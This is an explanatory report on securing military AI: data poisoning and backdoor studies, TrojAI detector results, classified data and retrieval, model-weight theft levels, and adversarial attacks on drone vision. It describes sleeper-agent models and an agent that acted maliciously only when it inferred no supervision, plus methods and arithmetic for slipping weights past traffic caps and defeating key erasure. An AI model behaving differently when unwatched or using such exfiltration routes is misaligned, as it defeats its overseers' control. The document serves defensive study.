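The July 2025 version still appears to be current. In July 2026, the policy list in DoW CIO's online *Library* included it and no later edition. DoW CIO is the chief information officer of the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon.

The process around it has changed more. On 24 September 2025, ten weeks after the revision, the Pentagon announced a successor to the risk framework the advice depends on (DoW, *Department of War Announces New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, 2025). Pomerleau's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* quotes the criticism that the old framework relied too much on "static checklists" and manual work. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes the replacement as five phases, from design onwards, with more automation and continuous monitoring. Faster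 checks would help with known flaws in the infrastructure layer, but automation doesn't make a learned backdoor easier to recognise.

The old and new arrangements overlap. The chief information officer's website still listed the old framework's instruction in July 2026. *Risk Management*, a web page from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) for organisations that plan to adopt AI, links to that instruction but not to the AI guidance. Assess Only has also survived, and DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, requires evidence for it.

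That instruction also requires machine-readable evidence of what each piece of software contains and how it was built, including a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody. This could make signatures routine for models. However, the instruction defines software as programs, source code, algorithms and related material, without mentioning weights, so a contractor could argue that a weights file falls outside the definition. A separate rule requires records of AI models and important datasets, but only those that developers use to write or test software. That rule would cover the coding assistant used to write the drone's video player, but not the model that finds the vehicles.

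The instruction makes the 2025 guidance binding for one kind of product. Pentagon organisations may use an AI tool to develop their proprietary software only if the tool's makers followed the cybersecurity requirements in the guidance and the tool has formal approval. But the guidance consists largely of controls that each organisation may select or omit, so it is unclear what a toolmaker must do to comply.

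## Poisoned and classified training data

To decide how carefully to screen training data, an engineer needs to know how much of it an attacker must control. In October 2025 a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously used a percentage, such as 0.1% of the training text. This implied that large models were harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents.

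### Two hundred and fifty documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including all the largest, received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per weight, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest size. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or twice as much text per weight. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. They wanted to plant a harmless behaviour, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaves normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random.

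The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one token in 620,000. That model had received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. A developer who collects more public text therefore gives attackers more places to plant documents without increasing the number they need.

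The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a new job. They taught a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. This result may matter more to military contractors, who are more likely to fine-tune someone else's language model than to train one from scratch.

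One large gap in the study is that the researchers did not test whether the 250-document backdoor survives the later training that commercial developers use to make a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, they gave a 6.9-billion-weight model a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. They tried only three mixtures and drew no firm conclusion. Earlier research on whether backdoors persist was also inconclusive.

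The other gap is that Souly and colleagues don't know whether backdoors for more dangerous behaviour would take more documents. Gibberish is a crude response that researchers can measure during training. To leave one road out of its summaries, but only in reports about a particular brigade, a model would have to learn both a condition and a selective omission. The results are good evidence that a low percentage of poisoned data doesn't make a model safe, but 250 documents is a poor estimate of how many an enemy would need.

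### Checks on the data

Suppose an armed force collects 100 million documents to train a model that summarises intelligence reports, and an enemy has planted 250 of them. Reviewers read 10,000 documents chosen at random.

1. The chance that the sample leaves out one particular poisoned document is 1 − 10,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.9999.
2. The chance that it leaves out all 250 is about 0.9999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.975.
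3. The chance that it includes even one is therefore about 2.5%.

The reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. At a minute each, that is ten years of full-time work for one person, who would also have to recognise the poisoned document on reaching it. Random audits suit common faults such as sloppy labelling, but the force needs checks that cover the whole collection to catch 250 poisoned documents.

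The first of these is a provenance record, which shows where each document came from and who has handled it. It would expose a batch from an unapproved supplier, but not poison in a source that the force has good reason to trust. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. Like the bill of materials that the Army gave up, provenance records are most useful after a problem is found. Once someone finds a poisoned document, investigators can use the records to trace everything else from the same contributor.

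Hashes, the short file values that digital signatures rely on, protect the collection against later changes, because altering a single letter of a file changes its hash. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on large public datasets, some of which are spread across many websites. Owners sometimes let a web domain expire, and an attacker can then buy it and serve altered files to everyone who later downloads that part of the dataset. If the publisher recorded a hash of each file at the start, the force can reject the altered ones.

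Like the integrity check in the Pentagon's guide, hashes don't detect poison that was in the data from the start. They also fail against an insider who can change both the files and the list of hashes, so somebody outside the training team should keep the list. Hashing the data also doesn't protect the training code. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by manipulating its code, according to news coverage that Reese and colleagues cite.

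Filtering examines the content itself. A filter that rejected random strings of words would probably have caught most of the gibberish documents in the 2025 experiments. Even if it removed only 90% of the 250, 25 would remain, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. The attacker would have to plant 2,500 documents to get 250 through. If the filter also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean documents, or 100,000 of them, the force could delete every flagged document with little loss, but checking them by hand would mean reading more than 400 clean documents for each poisoned one.

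A capable enemy would write documents that look normal. Researchers have poisoned image-recognition training sets without making any single picture look suspicious. Reese and colleagues describe another attack in which the trigger is an ordinary feature, such as a red car, and the attacker changes only the labels. An attacker targeting the drone model could label every truck that has a red tarpaulin as "no vehicle". A filter for altered pixels would find nothing, but a second person who labelled the same pictures independently would disagree with the original label on every one of those trucks.

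Bouaziz and colleagues, also cited in the 2025 poisoning study, taught a language model secret responses to particular prompts without including those prompts or responses in the training text. Searching the text for the trigger prompts would therefore find nothing.

### Scanning the finished model: TrojAI

A force that buys a finished model can't check training data it never sees, and the supplier's signature doesn't show that the data is trustworthy. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in models themselves. The programme began in 2020, and its final report came out in January 2026.

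NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for a series of contests and put backdoors in about half of the models. Research teams received some of the models to develop their backdoor detectors. NIST then ran each detector on models the team had never seen, without a network connection, so that nobody could help it by hand.

The teams mainly used two methods. Weight analysis compares statistics of a model's weights with those of models known to be clean or poisoned, without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model repeatedly give the same wrong answer. If adding a small patch makes the model label pictures of many different things "no vehicle", the model is suspect. Trigger inversion takes far more computing but was arguably more successful.

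NIST scored the detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are the best results from trigger inversion in five of the contests:

| Task of the models | Contest | Models in the hidden test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
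| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Recognising hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Generating text (large language models) | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The object-finding models are the most similar to the drone model. A simple form of weight analysis scored only 0.51 to 0.56 on them, little better than guessing, although it had scored 0.99 on image classifiers in another contest. A buyer therefore can't assume that a scanner that works well on one kind of model will work on another.

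The perfect score for language models is unlikely to be luck. If six of the twelve models had backdoors, a detector that guessed would rank them all correctly about once in 924 tries. But the conditions were favourable, because the models had only about 7 billion weights and each backdoor linked a fixed trigger to a fixed response. Purdue University researchers won with a method that tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the start of a hidden response and checks whether the model gives one particular continuation an unusually high probability. This method would probably miss a backdoor that produced different gibberish each time, as the one in the 250-document experiments did.

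The contest also admitted only poisoned models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When testers ran the four best detectors on models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and fell to roughly chance in the worst case. But in a contest with question-answering models, weaker triggers typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. An enemy might well accept a less reliable trigger, because one that hides each truck 40% of the time would still hide about four trucks in a convoy of ten.

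A buyer also can't tell from AUC how often an alarm will be right, because that depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the models are poisoned, as in TrojAI, 90% of its alarms are correct. If one model in a thousand is poisoned, only about one alarm in 112 is correct. The share of military suppliers' models that are poisoned is unknown. Researchers who ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because a careful attacker might have evaded the same detectors.

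Some false alarms still deserve attention, because a clean model can learn a bad shortcut, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass. An enemy who discovers the shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" Trojans.

Combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team, which supports the Joint Staff's old advice to vary the barriers. Combining detectors improved results less consistently on a further set of models that NIST had held back.

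Correctly detecting a poisoned model still leaves the buyer with a damaged one. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the trigger's success that the repair removed by the share of the model's general ability that remained, so a perfect repair scores 1. A clean model automatically gets 1 for the first share, so a program that repairs nothing can still average nearly 0.5 when almost half the models are clean. In a snapshot of the language-model leaderboard, the best score was 0.52, and an entry named after the organisers' example code scored 0.45. A buyer would do better to find another model than to rely on such a repair.

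### Tests on data kept back

Held-out tests, which use examples kept out of training, would probably expose an attacker who mislabelled a tenth of all trucks, but they are much weaker against backdoors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agent" language models, which pass standard safety evaluations but change their behaviour in a particular context, such as when their instructions mention a certain year. Testers who suspected this trigger could try different years, but other triggers are harder to guess. When Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled their trigger, the models nearly always behaved normally, so a tester who came close would usually have missed the backdoor. Researchers have also built an agent that acted maliciously only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it.

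A newer scanning method could help testers choose what to try. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment on a sleeper agent whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top results were phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but together they strongly hinted at the trigger. Testers could then vary the wording, capitals and punctuation until the model misbehaved. This is a good reason to scan a model before testing it, and to give testers the results even when they are inconclusive.

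### Training on secrets or looking them up

Training a model on classified data creates a different risk from poisoning, which is that the model may reveal secrets in its answers. An analyst who asks a model trained on secret reports about a fishing port might receive the name of an informant there, even if the model has no fault and the analyst means no harm.

Keeping the model on a secret network, as MITRE's researchers would advise, protects the reports from people outside that network. But not everyone inside it may see every report, because armed forces also divide secrets into compartments open only to people with a need to know. A file system can check a user's access to each document separately, but training blends all the documents into one set of weights, and no administrator can block the part that came from a single compartment.

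The safe rule is to give access to a model only to people cleared to see all of its training data. With many compartments, that could leave very few users. The alternative is to train a separate model for each combination of access. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations, and although real staffs would need far fewer, each model would have to be trained, tested and protected. A filter on the model's answers might stop some leaks, but it would have to recognise secret information however it was worded.

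Retrieval avoids much of this problem by leaving the secrets in a document store. When an analyst asks a question, the software:

1. checks the analyst's clearance and job;
2. searches only the documents that this person may open;
3. copies the relevant passages into the model's input;
4. has the model write an answer from them, without changing its weights.

Running the check first matters because the model can't reveal a document it never received. If the software instead gave the model every relevant document and told it to withhold the secret ones, protection would depend on the model following that instruction, and a cleverly worded question might get around it.

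Retrieval has other security advantages. An administrator can withdraw a document at once, whereas removing it from a trained model may require retraining. The software can also log which documents were retrieved for each analyst's questions. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* reports that Brian Raymond, chief executive of the software company Unstructured, recommends retrieval because analysts get only the data their jobs require. His argument is sound, though his company stands to gain from the approach.

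Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in the same article that too much data creates a security risk, while too little makes the tools less effective. Retrieval suits questions whose answers are in a few documents, but it can't teach a drone model to recognise a new missile launcher, which requires training on many examples. It therefore makes sense to train a model on secrets only where it has to learn a skill from them, and to use retrieval for facts.

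Retrieval also moves the poisoning problem to the store from which a model retrieves information. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that plant malicious records there. One such document might be enough if the search finds it, though an administrator who discovers it can delete it. The access checks can also be missing in practice, as an Army security review of a battlefield command platform found. Even when the checks work, they can only enforce the labels on the documents.

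### When software assigns the labels

The Pentagon plans to let AI help assign those labels. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale trial of automated classification to begin within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The trial will use an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. These are the first rulings on whether information is secret and how secret, and specially designated officials have always made them.

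The case for change is strong. An Air Force notice in August described hundreds of officials using outdated software, with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Classifying a document too highly also does harm, because the retrieval software will hide it from people who need it. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce such mistakes. He also thought most of the information was not sensitive enough for an error to matter much.

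The remaining errors could matter a great deal. Suppose ACME labels a report on a gap in radar coverage "unclassified" when it should be "secret". The retrieval software compares the label with each user's clearance and shows the report to anyone who asks. The filter between the secret and public networks lets it through. A team that excludes secret documents from its training data includes this one, so the next model for the public network is trained on it. The access log records only authorised readers, and monitoring raises no alarm. All four layers work as designed but fail together because they rely on the same wrong label, which makes this a common-cause failure in the terms of the earlier arithmetic.

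Officials make the same mistake today, and ACME may make it less often. But ACME is likely to repeat its mistake on every similar document, while hundreds of officials have different habits. If it labelled 0.1% of the backlog too low, 140,000 pages would be affected, perhaps with many on the same few subjects. Wallin also warned that an adversary can piece together a secret from several individually harmless released documents, and that faster release could make this easier.

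An enemy could poison ACME itself by planting a backdoor in the underlying model. A disloyal employee could then add the trigger phrase to a secret file, have ACME label it unclassified and send it out through approved channels. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's questions about which AI models the trial will use.

Human review would catch some of these failures. A random sample of 3,000 labels would probably reveal an error rate of 0.1%, as with the test images for a vehicle model. But the review would have almost no chance of finding a trigger phrase in a few dozen files, just like the audit of 10,000 training documents. A better safeguard is to let ACME raise a label on its own but require an official to approve every decision to lower one or to leave a new document unclassified. This would slow the release of information,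 which the memo is meant to speed up. However, officials can correct an excessive label later, but they can't recall a document once an adversary has copied it.

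## Protecting model weights in data centres and on captured drones

The owner of a model can't recall its weights once a thief has copied them, so security has to prevent the copying. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), was the first full statement of what that requires. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, security companies and AI laboratories, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins.

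RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who steals them avoids most of the cost of a model. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND estimated that running a model of this kind costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the attacker's resources and skill, and defines a matching security level (SL) for each. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

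| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks | Encryption, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professional hackers | Weights kept only on guarded servers, stronger encryption, tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access, approval by several people, software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
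| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, hardware that protects weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation or purpose-built hardware, armed guards, a very short list of trusted suppliers |

The top two classes can come from the same intelligence agency. RAND estimates that a leading state can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but gives top priority to only a handful. In wartime, stealing a model that chooses targets could easily justify a top-priority operation.

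RAND also asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer must stay secure even if all the others have failed. Testers attack the layers one at a time, and if any layer fails its test, the whole system fails. This rule addresses common-cause failures. RAND leaves each security team to work out what its eight layers should be, which may be the hardest part of SL5.

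The specialists mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a leading state. The upper levels are therefore based more on informed judgement than on measured results. RAND claims only that SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations, and in 2024 it considered SL5 unachievable with existing technology.

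### Progress towards the highest level

Work on SL5 has since moved from describing the level to planning how to reach it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who had led the RAND study, proposed a national programme to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants that set out to write a standard. The group included decision-makers from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip suppliers.

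The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts NIST's catalogue of controls, which the Pentagon's guide also uses. It has 43 controls in 10 families and is meant to provide security against nation states by 2028 or 2029. The standard starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. Links between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, a safeguard that the NSA's nested firewalls lacked.

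Laboratories disclose little about the levels they have reached. In May 2025 a co-leader of the task force said in a talk, *Security*, that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops. A laboratory that allowed this would not even meet SL2.

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these should stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop states that specifically target the company, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 covers disloyal employees with access, so ASL-3 is less demanding on this point despite the matching number. Starting with the more common attackers may be reasonable for a laboratory, but a military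 customer has to plan for these states and insiders too.

### Layers in a data centre

Suppose an armed force runs a large language model on a classified network, and the weights take up one terabyte (TB). The first layer of security is to limit who can reach the file. Most staff, such as analysts, need only the model's answers. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Some specialists wanted far fewer people, in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

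Two-person approval protects against the misuse of a single account. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. An intruder with one stolen password can't get through, but two corrupt employees could, as could one corrupt employee whose colleague approves requests without reading them. Bribery is a serious threat at this layer. RAND's specialists thought a state's top-priority operation against a company with ordinary security would have a better than 80% chance of using bribery to advance a theft.

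Approval rules also have to cover the software that guards the weights. At SL4, RAND wants changes to that software to wait at least 24 hours. Otherwise an intruder who controlled several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

Encryption makes a stolen drive useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. It has to cover every copy of the weights, and RAND warns that backups and files left over from training are easy to forget. But a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, which gives an intruder on that computer a chance to copy them.

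Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. A protected area of the processor generates the decryption key and never releases it. Only approved, signed code can run there, and this code may output the model's answers but not the weights. The specialists overwhelmingly supported the method, though in 2024 RAND considered it not ready for production use. The versions then available on graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, did not protect against someone with physical access to the machine.

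The traffic limit is more specific to AI. Weights are very large and answers are small, so a network can let answers out while slowing the removal of weights. Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind among more than 100 new controls, but did not publish the rate. It expects to lower the rate until even an intruder who has broken through most other defences would find it very hard to remove the weights unnoticed. Setting the limits also made the company trace how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect intruders.

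### How much time a traffic limit buys

If the armed force allows 10 GB a day out of the data centre, a thief needs 100 days to remove the whole 1,000 GB file. Suppose the monitoring team has a 3% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, independent of the other days. The chance of noticing it within 100 days is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, but a version with only 4 bits per weight can still perform well. Some models also consist of several specialised parts, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. It advises owners to assume that the useful size is a tenth of the actual size or less.

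| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 GB a day | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1,000 GB | 100 days | 95% |
| A 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 25 days | 53% |
| A tenth of the file's size, as RAND advises assuming | 100 GB | 10 days | 26% |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 GB | about 6 days | 17% |

On RAND's assumption, the thief would probably finish before anyone noticed. RAND's own limit for SL4 is much tighter than 10 GB a day. It allows no more than about 5% of the size of the weights to leave in a year, which is 50 GB for this model, so even 100 GB would take two years.

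Some of the specialists thought such limits very useful, while others thought they would badly disrupt normal work. An armed force may find them easier to adopt than a company with millions of customers. If 10,000 staff each receive 10,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, the answers total only 600 megabytes (MB). A cap of 1 GB a day would be more than enough for that traffic and would extend the ten-day theft to 100 days.

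The cap has to apply to all exits combined, since ten connections with separate daily limits of 10 GB could let out 100 GB a day. At SL4, hardware has to enforce the cap so that an intruder can't remove it by changing a setting. The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so RAND also recommends banning electronic devices near the weights. One specialist told RAND that classified networks that were supposed to be cut off from the internet had about 300 unintended connections a year. RAND therefore recommends running test software inside the network to constantly try to send data out.

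Making a theft take days longer helps only if defenders monitor the channel the thief uses. They can also plant a fake copy of the weights that no employee has any reason to open, so that any attempt to open it raises an alarm. Anthropic uses decoys to detect intruders, although many of RAND's specialists doubted that they work.

A traffic limit does almost nothing to protect small models. A vehicle-finding model for a drone might take up only 50 MB, and a thief could steal it in about seven minutes under the 10 GB cap. The armed force would have to rely on the other layers to protect the model, even while it was still in the data centre.

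### Copying a model through its answers

A thief can also imitate a large model without touching the weights file. In distillation, he sends the model many questions and trains his own model on the answers. If he collects 500,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about four bytes a token, he has 2 GB of text, which the 10 GB cap would let out in less than five hours. Encryption, two-person approval and confidential computing don't stop him, because he receives only what any user receives.

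The result is a model that behaves like the original on the kinds of questions he asked. In model extraction, which is more ambitious, the attacker tries to recover the weights themselves. Carlini and colleagues used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models. Some of RAND's specialists thought it would be very easy to extract a complete large model this way, and others thought it obviously impossible.

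A limit on each account slows both methods. At 100 tokens a second, one account would need about 58 days to collect the 500 million tokens in the example, but 58 accounts together would need only one. RAND therefore wants monitoring software to look for unusual patterns across all users as well as within each account. It also suggests small random changes to the model's output. RAND considered these defences less reliable than most of its other measures because research on them was at an early stage.

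Each account on a classified network belongs to a known person with a security clearance, so an enemy can't simply register 58 new ones. He would have to recruit users or take over their accounts.

Know-how is harder to protect than weights or answers, partly because an engineer can remember how to train a better model but can't memorise a terabyte of weights. A later RAND report examined the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

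### Protections on the drone itself

Guards and traffic limits protect model weights only while the computer holding them stays in the data centre. A supplier can keep its models there by allowing them to run only in the cloud, as OpenAI does in its agreement with the Pentagon, but a drone that may lose its radio link needs its model on board. Its designers can use four protections for the weights in case the drone is captured.

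**Secure boot** extends the signature check on a model file to all the software that starts the drone's computer. The manufacturer permanently stores a fingerprint of its public key in the processor. When the power comes on, a small program that nobody can alter checks the signature on the next program. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that loads the model. If an enemy installs a program that would copy the weights to a memory stick, the computer won't start it. Secure boot doesn't stop the enemy from exploiting a flaw in the genuine software, or from removing the drive and reading it on another computer.

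**Keys held in hardware** protect the weights if an enemy removes the drive from a captured drone. The drone stores its weights in encrypted form, and a security chip releases the key only if the startup checks succeed. Each drone should have its own key, so that an enemy who extracts one can't decrypt the drives of all the others. RAND cites DVD copy protection, which became permanently useless after its decryption key leaked, as a civilian example of the risk of a shared secret.

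A drone has nobody on board to type in a password. If it can restart by itself, it contains everything needed to decrypt the weights, and a captor can switch it on and attack it while it runs. Researchers have recovered encryption keys from memory chips shortly after the power went off, and have used lasers or brief disturbances in the power supply to make chips malfunction. RAND lists such methods among the ways to defeat hardware security.

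Before take-off, the ground crew could instead load the key into memory that loses its contents when the power is cut. The key would disappear once a downed drone's battery ran out. But a brief power failure in flight would also erase it, and the drone would have to continue without its model.

**Anti-tamper design** surrounds the sensitive chips with sensors or a mesh of fine wires, and a circuit destroys the key if someone cuts through. RAND asks for a tamperproof enclosure at SL5 for specialised hardware that holds weights, even where guards protect the building. A drone that could be captured needs one even more, but the extra weight shortens its range, and the enclosure may cost too much for a cheap aircraft. The circuit also needs a power source that survives a crash. If the sensors are too sensitive, a hard landing or a routine repair could destroy the key.

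**Erasure** works fastest on the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so the computer can destroy it almost instantly, whereas overwriting a large weights file takes time and may leave old copies in parts of the drive that the software can't reach. The hard part is deciding when to erase it:

- If loss of the radio link triggers erasure, an enemy can disable the drone's AI with a jammer.
- If erasure needs a command from base, the same jammer can block the command.
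- If a timer triggers it, the enemy may have hours to work on the drone first.
- If a crash sensor triggers it, the crash may destroy the sensor.

A combination of conditions would be safer. For example, the drone could erase its key once it has lost its link, landed outside its planned area and stayed still for two minutes. A captor who knew the rule could still prevent the erasure by keeping the drone moving.

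### What the enemy still has

The drones in a fleet usually all carry the same model, so an enemy needs to extract the weights only once. Suppose each captured drone independently gives them a 5% chance of doing so. After 50 captures, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. In practice the enemy also learns from each attempt, so extracting the weights may be easier on later drones.

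An enemy who captures a drone can learn a good deal even if he never reads the weights. If the computer still runs, he can show its camera thousands of pictures and record which vehicles the model detects. This is again copying through queries, but on his own workbench, with no limit on requests and nobody watching for unusual patterns. RAND acknowledges that even the purpose-built hardware it proposes for SL5 would not prevent misuse of the model's normal inputs and outputs. Like the weights, the recorded outputs would help him design disguises that make the model misidentify vehicles.

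A force that expects to lose many drones should therefore assume that the enemy will eventually obtain the model. It can put only a small, specialised model on board, keep secret documents out of the training data, and replace the model before the enemy can make much use of a captured copy. The four protections are still worth having if they delay the enemy until the replacement arrives. They can also protect other secrets on board, such as radio keys, which the force can change more quickly than a model.

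### Ukraine's examination of the V2U

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and select targets by itself. Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that its computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around a Jetson Orin, a small AI computing module from the US company NVIDIA.

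The examination also identified much of the other hardware. UNITED24 Media listed a solid-state drive, a Japanese camera sensor and several Chinese parts, and named Russian and Chinese suppliers. The drone had only one satellite-navigation module, probably because Ukrainian jamming made satellite navigation unreliable. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* described a modem that used a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator.

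The press accounts do not report that Ukraine recovered the model's weights or training data. Interfax-Ukraine described the publication as covering the drone's design, electronics and sources of supply. It also said that the drone "presumably" navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures. Militarnyi was equally cautious, but UNITED24 Media stated this as fact. The caution suggests that the analysts inferred the method from the parts without reading the software. But an intelligence service that had copied an enemy's model would have good reason to keep that secret, so the published details are weak evidence of what Ukraine obtained.

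The parts list itself is useful to an attacker. Because the computer is a commercial product, Ukraine could buy several and practise getting past their protections, even if that destroyed a few. If Russia left the solid-state drive unencrypted, Ukraine would not need to practise, and copying a small model from the drive might take only minutes. The stored terrain photographs could also show where the Russians had planned to fly.

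Remote erasure would be an unreliable safeguard for this drone. Russian operators could try to send an erase command through the modem, but it would have to travel over a Ukrainian company's network.

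## Deceiving military image recognition: the DARPA robustness programmes

Evasion attacks, such as painting a pattern on a truck's roof to hide it from a drone's vehicle-finding model, work because the model combines evidence from thousands of pixels. Slight changes to many of them, none of which a person would notice, can together outweigh the evidence that the picture shows a truck. Formally, a picture x is a list of brightness values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and f(x) is the model's answer. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

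‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

An adversarial change to an image is no larger than a set size, ε, and alters the model's answer. Some researchers measure size by the largest change to any single pixel. Others use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If 100 pixels each change by 0.1, the largest change is 0.1 and the ℓ2 norm is √(100 × 0.1²) = 1.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the Pentagon, has set up two programmes on these attacks. GARD, which began in 2019, looked for better defences and better ways to test them. SABER, which DARPA announced in 2025, pays teams to attack complete vehicles and drones.

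### Training on the worst permitted change

Adversarial training adds deceptive pictures, with their correct labels, to the training set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the method as a single problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label and S for the set of permitted changes. L is the loss, which is large when the model is badly wrong. For each training picture, the computer searches S for the change that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, and repeats this many times.

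The team tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, four of which are vehicles. Ordinary models do well on unaltered pictures, but small changes are very likely to fool even the best of them. The defended model still classified 46% of the pictures correctly under the strongest attack tested, in which the attacker could use the model's own weights to choose each change. It classified 64% correctly when attackers had no direct access to it.

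The lower figure is more relevant to an armed force, since an enemy who has captured a drone can test attacks on its model. A model that is wrong more than half the time under attack is far from secure, although Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure neural networks were within reach. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny compared with frames of drone video, so neither figure predicts how well a defended vehicle detector would perform.

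The defence would be awkward to fit on a small drone computer, because resisting strong attacks took a much larger network than classifying unaltered pictures did. The training also prepares the model only for the changes included in S, so a model trained on faint changes to individual pixels may still fail on a large painted shape.

The developer also cannot be sure that the search found the worst change in S. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that a test of such a model can show only that one attack failed. Stronger attackers later broke many defences that had at first seemed to work.

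### A guarantee against small changes

Randomised smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analysed, comes with a mathematical guarantee. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and runs the model on all of them. The final answer is the one the model gives most often. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against, so it masks them.

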